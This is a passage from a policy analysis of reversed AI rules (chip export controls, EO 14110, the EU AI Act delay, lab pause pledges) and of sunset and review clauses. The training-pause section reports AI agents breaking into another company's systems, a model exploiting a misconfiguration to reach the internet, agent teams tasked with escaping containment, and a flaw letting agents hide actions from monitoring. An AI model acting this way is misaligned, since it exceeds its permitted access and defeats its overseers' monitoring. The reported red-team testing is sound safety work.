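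According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the suspension created an opening for Chinese companies to obtain advanced American chips outside China. A prior assessment might have caught this side effect. The department closed the opening about a year later, in guidance issued over a weekend, but did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. NTD reports that it is unclear how many chips companies had exported by then.

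The bureau formally rescinded the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the press release. The bureau noted in the rescission that the rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Bargaining over the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. According to Nvidia, officials cited a risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Three months later the administration told Nvidia it could resume sales. Becher attributes the reversal to intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had held meetings at the White House and in Beijing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that H20 sales were part of a trade deal with China over rare-earth magnets.

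The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* reports that in August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences. The payments are a benefit to weigh against the danger of the sales, but they do not reduce that danger. If the risk of the H20 being used in a Chinese supercomputer was too high in April, it was just as high in August. The government may have decided that keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips was worth that risk. Huang had long argued this, and he could be right, but the administration published no estimate of the benefit or the risk.

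In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Until then, the bureau had presumed that it would refuse such licences. Now it would decide case by case, if the exporter met several conditions:

- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
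- Sales to China may not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.

Eligible chips also faced a 25 percent tariff when passing through the United States. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) quotes Kessler, the bureau's head, as saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". That is a sound reason to revisit a chip limit, since the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best product. Democratic senators objected that the H200 could still help China's military and its hackers.

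The bureau took no public comments beforehand. It classed the rule as significant, which normally requires an assessment of costs and benefits, but in the published text it quantified only the added paperwork, which it expected to be 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours spent filling them in. The text has no estimate of how many chips China would buy or what Chinese developers could do with them.

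As of late 2026, the bureau still reviews H200 exports case by case, and the administration has not approved Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips for China. Beijing also restricts imports to encourage Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that it gave no reason. Any review of the January rule will have to separate the rule's effects from those of Beijing's and Nvidia's decisions.

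### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that can't buy an American chip may be able to rent one in another country. The interim final rule that ended the diffusion rule in November 2026 also restricts these rentals. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA cites a calculation that the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Data centres already above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

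The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier reports the shipment. The bureau says the risk of diversion is higher in these countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the last day for comments, two months after the rule took effect.

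The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing limits on shipments. The announcement doesn't estimate how much computing power Chinese companies were renting. Unusually, it states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it.

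Six unnamed sources told Axios that Trump approved action in May, August and early November against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, but that Lutnick repeatedly delayed it and warned of a trade war. The Commerce Department denied one part of this account, a confrontation between Lutnick and the treasury secretary. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that the rule came days after Huang resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. If Axios' sources are right, officials had a classified warning about Megaspeed by May but issued the rule only after a public scandal.

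The new rule is stricter in one respect than the one it replaced. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the diffusion rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence, as a low-volume order. The comparison is rough because the two limits apply to different transactions. WilmerHale also doubts that the bureau has authority for all of the rule, because the bureau used to advise that its controls did not cover renting out computing power and had asked Congress for a law to change that. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law.

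### Executive Order 14110 and its reporting duties

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report to the Commerce Department on the training, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report those too. The legal basis for these requirements was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

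The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey in early 2024. That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation that would require quarterly reports, and this time it asked for comments first. The bureau expected the regulation to cover at most 15 companies and take them about 5,000 hours a year in total, or around 330 hours per company, which is about two months of one person's work.

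The bureau never issued a final version. On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in a document that cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Three days later he signed a second order, in which he described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation. He told officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

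Neither order included an assessment of the reporting duties. If the bureau's estimate was right, the reports cost the companies too little to be much of a barrier. However, little may have been lost through the revocation, because the government has never said publicly what it learned from the pilot survey or whether the reports changed any decision.

The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up just after Biden's order, continued under a new name, CAISI, and later tested Fable 5. Its agreements with developers were voluntary, so they did not depend on the revoked reporting duties. The Trump administration introduced its own incident-reporting requirement 21 months after ending those duties.

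### The European Union postpones its high-risk duties

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. According to *Digital Omnibus On AI* (De Smedt, 2026), the law delays the start by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone systems, and by 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, for systems built into products such as medical devices. The law also bans some uses of AI, including making sexual images of people without their consent.

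When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, argued that technical standards and guidelines had to be ready before the duties applied, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Outsiders could check this reason, since the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines. Without the standards, companies would have had to guess how to comply.

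The missing standards justified some delay, but they didn't determine how long it should be or whether every duty had to wait. For example, an employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell workers that it will use a high-risk system on them. The Commission accompanied its proposal with a staff working document instead of a full impact assessment. It does not appear to have estimated the harm that high-risk systems might do during the extra months.

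The Commission originally proposed that the duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards and guidance were ready, and by the end of 2027 or August 2028 at the latest (Borg Bugeja, 2026, *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal*). Parliament and the EU governments chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan more easily around a fixed date, but the duties won't start until December 2027 even if the standards arrive early.

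The delay may be permanent for some systems. Soares (2026) explains in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the Act does not apply to high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the developer significantly changes them, though systems for public authorities must comply from 2030. If a company starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027, before the duties begin, and never significantly changes it, private employers could use it for years without the Act's safeguards. Under the old timetable, the tool would have had to comply from its first day on sale. Companies therefore have a reason to release their riskiest systems before the new deadline, as Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned.

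Critics disagree about whether the law went too far. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry found the EU's wider effort to loosen its digital rules too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly buy time. Soares reports that two campaign groups that monitor lobbying counted the Commission's meetings in 2025 and found that 69 percent were with business groups and 16 percent with non-governmental organisations. These figures show who had access to officials, but they don't show that the standards were a pretext, since the standards really were late.

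The European Ombudsman had already criticised three of the Commission's other hurried proposals. In September 2026, the Ombudsman raised the general problem with Parliament's legal affairs committee in *Ombudsman findings regarding urgent decision making and better regulation* (Anjinho, 2026).

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set out in advance the safeguards it would need for increasingly dangerous models and committed to pause development if it did not have them in time.

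Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic wanted to avoid slowing its development.

One reasonable argument for the change is that if one company pauses while its rivals continue, the pause may remove only a small share of the danger, and a less careful company may take the lead. But the pause still removes whatever danger comes from the company's own model. The new condition also depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, not on how dangerous its model is. Under this policy, Anthropic could find that a model lacked adequate safeguards and keep developing it because a rival was close behind.

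### Training pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work later that year, after their models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Two days before restarting it, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own findings. The public learned a lot about the incident, but not what the pause cost or how OpenAI decided it could end.

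Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity evaluations. A training environment is a simulated setting where a model practises tasks. Anthropic does not appear to have published a test the environments had to pass before it used them again, or an estimate of the research time it lost.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. To test them, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source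 software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the problems, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI published these results on 23 October. They are more informative than anything that accompanied the end of the August pause, and the work also benefited people outside the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents discovered a flaw in Brotli, a common data-compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions.

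But OpenAI chose the tests and decided whether its safeguards had passed them. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified this. Training had already been running for three weeks.

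### Did evidence or politics drive the changes?

The table covers the main changes, including the end of the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

| Rule | Time in force | Who changed it | Reason given | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 chip limits | 1 year before the first major revision | Commerce Department | Exporters were avoiding the limits | Details of the gap, no measure of the effect on China |
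| AI diffusion rule | 22 months, never enforced | Commerce Department under a new president | "Ill-conceived and counterproductive" | None with the 2025 announcement |
| H20 licence requirement | 3 months | Trump administration | Trade deal with China | None |
| Presumption against H200 sales | Until January 2026 | Commerce Department | American leadership in AI | Estimate of paperwork |
| Executive Order 14110 | Under 15 months | New president | Barriers to innovation | None |
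| EU high-risk duties | Postponed before they began | Parliament and EU governments | Standards not ready | Staff working document |
| Order against Anthropic | 18 days | Commerce Department | Suitable safeguards | Anthropic's account of the tests |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Over 2 years | Anthropic | Avoiding a slowdown | No estimate of the effect on risk |
| OpenAI's August pause | 2 weeks, longer for one run | OpenAI | Stronger controls | Reports on the July attack |
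| Anthropic's training pause | Several weeks | Anthropic | Security improvements | Company's own account |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | OpenAI | Safeguards tested and repaired | List of flaws, no costs |

The American withdrawals fit well with the claim that urgent AI rules change more because of negotiation and elections than because of evidence. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day, and his Commerce Department abandoned the diffusion rule less than four months later, before anyone could have observed its effects. The H20 and H200 decisions followed lobbying and talks with China. Anthropic's models returned after daily negotiations, although the company also had a new safeguard that government researchers had tested.

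The claim fits other cases poorly. The bureau revised the 2022 chip limits because Nvidia was selling products designed to avoid them. The EU postponed its requirements under pressure from industry, but also because the standards were late. OpenAI's September pause ended after tests found flaws and led to repairs.

American officials relied more on evidence when they tightened chip controls than when they loosened them. This may be because evasion is easy to see, as when a new chip just below the limit appears in a catalogue, while the sales and research that a rule prevents have to be estimated. But the November 2026 rule shows that officials can have evidence of evasion for months without acting on it. Eleven cases are also too few to establish a pattern, especially since most come from one country and two administrations.

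The government may have had secret evidence, such as intelligence about Chinese supercomputers, that informed both the H20 restriction and its reversal. A newly elected president is also entitled to accept more risk than the last one, even if the facts haven't changed. But when neither administration publishes an estimate, voters can't tell whether the new president disagrees about how dangerous the technology is or cares less about the danger.

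The legal form of a rule also affected how quickly it could end. The Commerce Department lifted its order against Anthropic in 18 days and reversed the H20 requirement in three months, because both concerned particular companies. Removing the diffusion rule from the regulations took 22 months. A private letter is therefore easier to correct if it proves mistaken, but officials can also more easily give it up in a negotiation while the danger remains.

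## Do expiry dates and mandatory reviews work?

The Commerce Department gave up on an AI diffusion rule after four months but took 22 months to remove it. A sunset clause would have ended the rule automatically unless its supporters got it renewed, whereas a review clause would only have required officials to reconsider it.

### How an expiry date changes the default

Suppose the US House and the president want to keep an AI law and the Senate wants to end it. If the law is permanent, it stays, because the Senate can't repeal it alone. If it is set to expire this month, it lapses even though nobody's views are different, because the House and the president can't renew it without the Senate.

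The idea of using this default as a safeguard is old. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton argued in 1787 that this would force Congress to reconsider the army regularly and give opponents a chance to warn the public.

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) compares the work that temporary and permanent laws create for legislators. A temporary law has to pass again at each expiry date to stay in force. But opponents of a three-year law have little reason to campaign for repeal in its second year, so its supporters put less effort into defending it between votes. The paper concludes that neither kind of law always creates less work.

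Gersen thought the main public benefit of temporary laws was better information. Legislators usually know more about a danger at the second vote than at the first, and fears inflated by a recent or vivid event may have faded. Lobbyists also have more reason to be honest if they will face the same legislators again. Venture capitalists do something similar when they pay a start-up in instalments and stop if it disappoints them. Gersen therefore favoured temporary laws as a response to newly recognised risks. He did not want legislators simply to wait for a panic to pass, because the public may have underestimated the danger before the alarm.

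Better information helps only if legislators use it. A temporary law can also produce misleading evidence about its own effects. If a rule requires expensive safeguards but expires in a year, some companies will do as little as possible and wait. Reviewers will then find that the rule achieved little, and legislators may let it expire even though it would have worked if companies had expected it to last.

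Jason Oh's *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (2015) raises a more basic doubt about expiry dates. In his model, renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would return if the temporary one lapsed, not on the temporary policy itself. Legislators could therefore renew a poor AI rule because they dislike having no rule at all, or let a good one lapse because a single powerful group is content with none.

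### The case for expiry dates in crisis laws

In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), Roberta Romano, the Yale critic of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, argues for sunset clauses. She says legislators can't resist acting in a financial crisis before anyone understands its causes, and often adopt proposals that campaigners had already written for other problems. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the global financial crisis, ran to 848 pages and required 400 new regulations. Regulators had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary.

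Romano would have such laws expire after five or six years, but she doesn't think an expiry date is enough. She thinks the law should also state how reviewers will judge it. For Dodd-Frank, they might ask whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses were paying more for credit. A panel of independent experts with its own budget would recommend renewing, revising or repealing the law. If congressional committees didn't act on the recommendation, the full House and Senate would automatically vote on it.

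John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, objected that the financial industry would dominate the second vote. He saw a crisis as a rare chance for scattered investors to defeat a well-organised industry, and he expected regulators to correct a law's excesses even if it had no expiry date. Romano replied that unions, pension funds and trial lawyers lobby year-round and businesses often disagree with one another. She also thought a public review would be harder for one group to control than an agency's technical revisions.

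Her reply is more convincing about reviews than about expiry. An industry that wants a law to end doesn't have to win over the expert panel if it can persuade enough senators to block renewal. An automatic vote gets a bill out of committee, but the bill can still fail. Gersen's example is the 1994 US ban on certain assault weapons, which lapsed in 2004 after lobbying by the National Rifle Association in an election year.

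### Temporary rules as experiments

A government can also use a temporary rule to find out what works. *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (Ranchordás, 2021) describes a government that raises the weekend speed limit by 20 km/h on some motorways for a fixed period, then compares traffic and air quality there with those on motorways that kept the old limit. Her earlier essay, *The Innovation State* (2015), also recommends "sunrise clauses", which delay a rule until certain conditions hold. The European Commission originally planned something similar for the AI Act, whose high-risk duties would have started once technical standards were ready.

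Governments often run these experiments badly. More than 50 Dutch statutes allowed experimental regulations by 2018, but Ranchordás finds that governments in general tend to end experiments early and evaluate them poorly. They may also design them so loosely that nobody can tell whether the new rule caused the result or would work elsewhere. An expiry date doesn't solve these problems. The June 2026 suspension, for example, was short but left researchers without a comparison group.

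### What can go wrong at the deadline

Gersen found no general pattern of either automatic renewal or automatic expiry. Legislators may renew a law out of habit. In one case he describes, the US Congress extended a tax credit for employers who hired people from disadvantaged groups, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But Congress also let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992, and it substantially rewrote the Superfund law on toxic waste when that came up for renewal in 1986.

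Each deadline also gives lobbyists another opportunity to influence the rule. Suppose a rule brings a company $10 million a year, and the company values each year's gain at 90 percent of the previous year's. A permanent rule is worth $100 million to the company and a one-year rule only $10 million. The company should spend less to influence any single vote on the one-year rule, but it has to lobby every year. *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code* (Viswanathan 2007) argues that expiring tax breaks let legislators extract benefits from lobbyists who want them renewed.

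Sunset clauses also make businesses and investors plan without knowing whether a rule will last. The tax scholar Rebecca Kysar is sceptical that this uncertainty brings much benefit, and argues in *Lasting Legislation* (2011) that sunset clauses don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. But Ranchordás says in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015) that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary to keep laws in step with society. Her point is strongest for a new technology, because a permanent rule that nobody expects to last offers little certainty either.

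The most serious danger for a safety rule is that legislators deadlock and it lapses. In an invented example, a hurried rule has a 40 percent chance of doing more harm than good. If the rule is permanent and harmful, it has an 80 percent chance of surviving, because repeal is difficult. With a sunset clause, a harmful rule has only a 30 percent chance of surviving, but a useful rule has a 20 percent chance of lapsing because legislators can't agree on a renewal.

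If keeping a harmful rule costs $1 billion, the permanent version has an expected loss of $320 million. The temporary version has an expected loss of $120 million from harmful rules that survive, plus 12 percent of the cost of losing a useful rule. If losing a useful rule also costs $1 billion, the total is $240 million and the sunset clause is better, but at $5 billion the total rises to $720 million and the permanent rule is better. The two versions break even at about $1.7 billion. The case for a sunset clause is weakest when a useful rule would prevent far more harm than a bad one would cause.

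### The USA PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks. According to Gersen, about half of the powers it gave the government were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress renewed most of them in March 2006 after a short extension. It made 14 surveillance powers permanent but set new expiry dates for the two most disputed others. One, Section 215, let investigators demand business records, and the other let them follow a suspect from phone to phone under a single court order. Congress also kept an expiry date on a 2004 power to monitor "lone wolf" suspects, foreigners with no known link to a terrorist group. It extended all three powers several times in 2010 and 2011.

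When Congress renewed section 215 of the Patriot Act, most of the public did not know that the National Security Agency was using it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Documents leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden revealed this in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

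The three powers came up for renewal again in June 2015. They lapsed for about a day before Congress passed a law that restored them but ended the bulk collection. The expiry date probably wouldn't have produced this reform without Snowden's leak, since Congress had already renewed section 215 several times while the programme was secret. But the date made the reform easier, because the programme's supporters could not keep the existing law by blocking a vote.

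A narrower programme then replaced the bulk collection. In February 2020, after the agency had shut it down, the board reported that the programme had cost $100 million over about four years and had led to one new investigation. The report was close to a cost-benefit review, and it came out a few weeks before the powers next expired, on 15 March.

Congress nevertheless let the powers lapse because it couldn't agree on a renewal. The House passed a bill on 11 March, but the Senate did not pass it before the deadline. In May the Senate approved a version with more privacy protections, but President Trump threatened to veto it and House leaders abandoned their vote. Investigators could still use the powers in cases that had begun before the deadline.

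All three powers lapsed, whether or not officials had used them. Officials had never used the lone-wolf power, so losing it probably did little harm. They had used the other two, which lapsed without Congress deciding that either was useless. The episode is evidence that a sunset clause can end a power that legislators would never have repealed, but it is much weaker evidence that these clauses end the powers that should end.

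### The Coronavirus Act

In March 2020, the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week. Most of the Act's temporary powers were set to expire after two years. Ministers had to report on them every two months, and the House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep them.

Members of Parliament voted to keep the temporary powers by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and approved them without a formal count in October 2021. The first debate lasted 90 minutes, and members could only keep or reject the powers as a whole.

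This made it hard to act on evidence about a single power. The Act let officials detain people who might be infectious. In May 2020 the Crown Prosecution Service reported that all 44 charges it had checked under the Act were wrong, because there was no evidence that the people charged might be infectious. Members could not use the six-monthly vote to remove that power alone, and it stayed in the Act until late 2021.

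Ministers did more than Parliament to cut back the Act. They ended 20 of the 40 temporary powers under the UK government's control before the two-year limit, and most of the rest expired on schedule in March 2022. The two-monthly reports may have helped, because ministers had to say which powers they were using. It is hard to tell how many powers ministers would have given up anyway as the pandemic eased.

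The votes also did not cover the most disruptive rules. Ministers imposed England's lockdowns under a public health law from 1984, so rejecting the Coronavirus Act's powers would not have ended a lockdown. A government can comply with every review clause in an emergency law while using older powers that have no such clauses.

### Sunset laws in American states

In the late 1970s, 35 American states passed sunset laws, under which government agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them. The Mercatus Center (2015), a research centre at George Mason University, found that states typically review an agency or law every four to twelve years. Legislative staff or state auditors usually conduct the review and recommend whether to keep, change or end the agency or law.

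In a Texas sunset review, an agency first evaluates itself. Sunset Advisory Commission staff then study its performance and costs, and the commission holds public hearings before making a recommendation. If legislators do nothing, the agency closes. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) reports that the commission reviewed 13 state bodies in 2024 and 2025.

Enthusiasm had faded by 1990 because the reviews took so much time and money, although more than 20 states kept some form of them. Gersen cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's view that sunset laws had removed only trivial regulations. Romano judges the early reviews more favourably. They closed some agencies, though no major ones, and improved how others worked. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a review can improve an agency without closing it.

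*Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compared the 50 states and found that sunset provisions reduced the amount of regulation more effectively than other kinds of review. That doesn't show whether the states removed the right regulations, because letting a useful safety rule lapse would also count as a success by this measure.

*An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026) studied economic results instead, comparing states that had adopted sunset laws with those that had not between 1963 and 2022. In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Ryan Quandt writes that laws that put agencies up for renewal had the most consistent benefits, though their size and duration varied between states. Laws that put individual rules up for renewal helped only if legislators reviewed the rules seriously and the rules would lapse without a vote; otherwise the dates became "symbolic deadlines".

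These results are useful but not conclusive. States choose whether to adopt sunset laws, and those that do may make other changes that help their economies. Quandt also works for the Cicero Institute, which promotes sunset laws. Evidence from laws that require a review of a licensing board every ten years is also only weakly relevant to a restriction that officials write in a weekend.

Expiry dates can also lose their effect when legislators keep a programme running without renewing it. In 1974, Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, and made its authorisation subject to periodic renewal. That authorisation ran out in 2013, but Congress continued to fund the agency.

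### Do officials carry out the reviews they owe?

A review clause avoids accidental lapses, but officials have less reason to finish the review if the rule continues without it. GAO found that American agencies had not issued final versions of 55 percent of their interim final rules, though some of those rules were temporary or recent.

Since 2015, British ministers have had to put a review clause in most regulations that affect business, or explain why they have not. The first review is normally due within five years. The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that checks the government's analysis, has complained that departments fail to complete many of these reviews.

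A review can also happen without changing anything. After the bombings in Madrid and London, the European Union adopted a 2006 directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications for six months to two years. The European Commission had to evaluate the directive by 15 September 2010. It finished seven months late, found serious shortcomings and said it would propose changes, but it never did. The directive stayed in force until the EU's highest court struck it down in April 2014 for violating the right to privacy.

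A sunset clause would have put more pressure on the Commission, but police forces might also have lost a measure they relied on before anyone had agreed on a replacement. Manns (2025) proposes a middle way in *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*. He wants inspectors general, who audit US agencies from within, to compare the predicted costs and benefits of major regulations with the actual ones. He suggests a pilot study before the whole government adopts the idea.

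Another option is to let an agency, instead of the legislature, renew its own rule. According to Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025), a presidential order told agencies to put one-year expiry dates on certain energy regulations. An agency can extend a regulation for up to five years at a time after taking public comments on its costs and benefits. This removes the risk of deadlock in Congress. But an agency that dislikes a regulation could let it expire without having to show that it failed.

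### How often should a rule be reviewed?

Frequent reviews cost money, while infrequent ones leave outdated rules in place. A simple formula shows how to balance the two. Suppose each review costs c and brings the rule fully up to date. The rule then becomes outdated again, and the monthly cost of this grows by k every month. If T is the number of months between reviews, the cost of being outdated rises from zero to kT and averages kT/2. The average monthly cost is therefore:

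c/T + kT/2

This is lowest when T = √(2c/k). Shops can use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock.

If a review costs $2 million and k is $1 million, the best interval between reviews is two months. If the rule becomes outdated more slowly and k is $0.25 million, the best interval is four months, so a rule that becomes outdated four times as fast needs review only twice as often.

| Months between reviews | Average monthly cost if k = $1m | Average monthly cost if k = $0.25m |
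|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.5m | $2.13m |
| 2 | $2.0m | $1.25m |
| 4 | $2.5m | $1.0m |
| 12 | $6.17m | $1.67m |
| 24 | $12.08m | $3.08m |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured k for an AI rule. But the table shows that small errors in the interval matter little. Reviewing twice or half as often as is best raises the cost by 25 percent. Waiting two years when the best interval is two months makes the cost six times as high.

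The formula doesn't account for the adjustments companies have to make each time a rule changes, or for the months reviewers may need to collect useful data. It also leaves out the possibility that a rule can suddenly become outdated, for example when someone releases a model that makes a restriction pointless. In that case officials should review the rule immediately instead of waiting for the scheduled date.

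The formula also assumes that every review leads to a correction. If only half do, the average cost of reviewing every two months in the first example doubles from $2 million to $4 million, because mistakes last longer. More frequent reviews can lower this only to about $3.5 million. Making sure officials act on reviews may therefore be worth more than scheduling more of them.

### Why AI needs frequent review but not frequent expiry

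AI models improve quickly compared with the usual intervals for reviewing laws. METR measures the length of task a model can complete by how long the task would take a skilled person. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) estimated that this length was doubling every 4.2 months, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) put the figure at roughly four months.

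At four months per doubling, the length would double six times over a two-year interval, a 64-fold increase. It would grow almost threefold even in the six months between votes on the Coronavirus Act. Romano's five or six years, or a state's ten-year cycle, would be far too long for a rule that depends on what current models can do.

These figures don't show that a rule's costs or a model's dangers double every four months. METR has also said that its current tasks can't reliably measure the longest task lengths, and the trend may slow. A rule that employers must tell workers about their use of AI might need few changes even if models improve rapidly, but a rule that limits models by their hacking ability or the computing power used to train them will become outdated much sooner.

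Rapid progress can make a rule too strict or too weak. A restriction on a model loses much of its purpose once many unrestricted models have the same abilities. But a threshold for safety testing may become too lenient if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. Reviewers can tighten or loosen a rule, while expiry can only remove it. If models are becoming more dangerous, an accidental lapse also does more harm the later it happens.

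The risk of a lapse grows with the number of deadlines. Suppose each renewal has a 5 percent chance of failing because of deadlock. A rule that expires every four months must be renewed six times in two years, so it has about a 26 percent chance of lapsing at least once. If officials instead review the rule every four months but it expires only after two years, they have just as many opportunities to correct it, and the chance of an accidental lapse stays at 5 percent.

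Short expiry dates make more sense for a restriction that one official imposes at great cost and on little evidence, such as the shutdown of a widely used model. Every extra week is expensive, and the official can renew the order quickly if the danger is real. The Cato Institute commentary suggests that a governor's emergency declaration over AI should lapse after about 14 days unless the legislature approves it. This would strongly check a governor who had exaggerated the danger. But many state legislatures meet for only part of the year, so an order responding to a real emergency could also lapse because nobody had called the members back in time.

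## How could the review of an urgent AI rule be fixed in advance?

Before an alarm, legislators can agree more easily on how to review an emergency order, when nobody knows which company it will bind. Several AI laws already require reviews, but of the whole statute and only every one to four years. In 2026 California's government, members of Congress and the Cato Institute each proposed limits on individual emergency orders, which might last only weeks.

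### Review clauses in current AI laws

As adopted in 2024, Article 112 of the EU AI Act sets three main deadlines for the European Commission. Every year, the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. It must report on narrower matters, such as how well supervision works, by August 2028 and evaluate the whole Act by August 2029, then repeat both reviews every four years.

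The 2029 evaluation will have little evidence on the postponed high-risk duties, which by then will have applied to stand-alone systems for about 20 months and to systems built into products for a year. The Act stays in force whatever the Commission finds, and changing its main duties requires a new law. The Commission can more quickly amend the computing threshold for models with "systemic risk", provided neither Parliament nor the governments object. Under Article 93 it can also request that a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but the article sets no date for reviewing such a request.

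California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, requires a narrower review. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must consider each year whether the law's definitions still cover the right models and companies, but the law does not require anyone to assess whether its duties work or what they cost. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes the result of the review as guidance to the legislature, which need not vote on it.

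Reviewers will also see few near misses. Developers must report only incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

Illinois and New York have similar laws. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said a new unit in the state's financial regulator would report on large developers every year. Annual reports can show whether a standing law is out of date, but they come too late to correct a three-week shutdown.

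### The 2026 proposals

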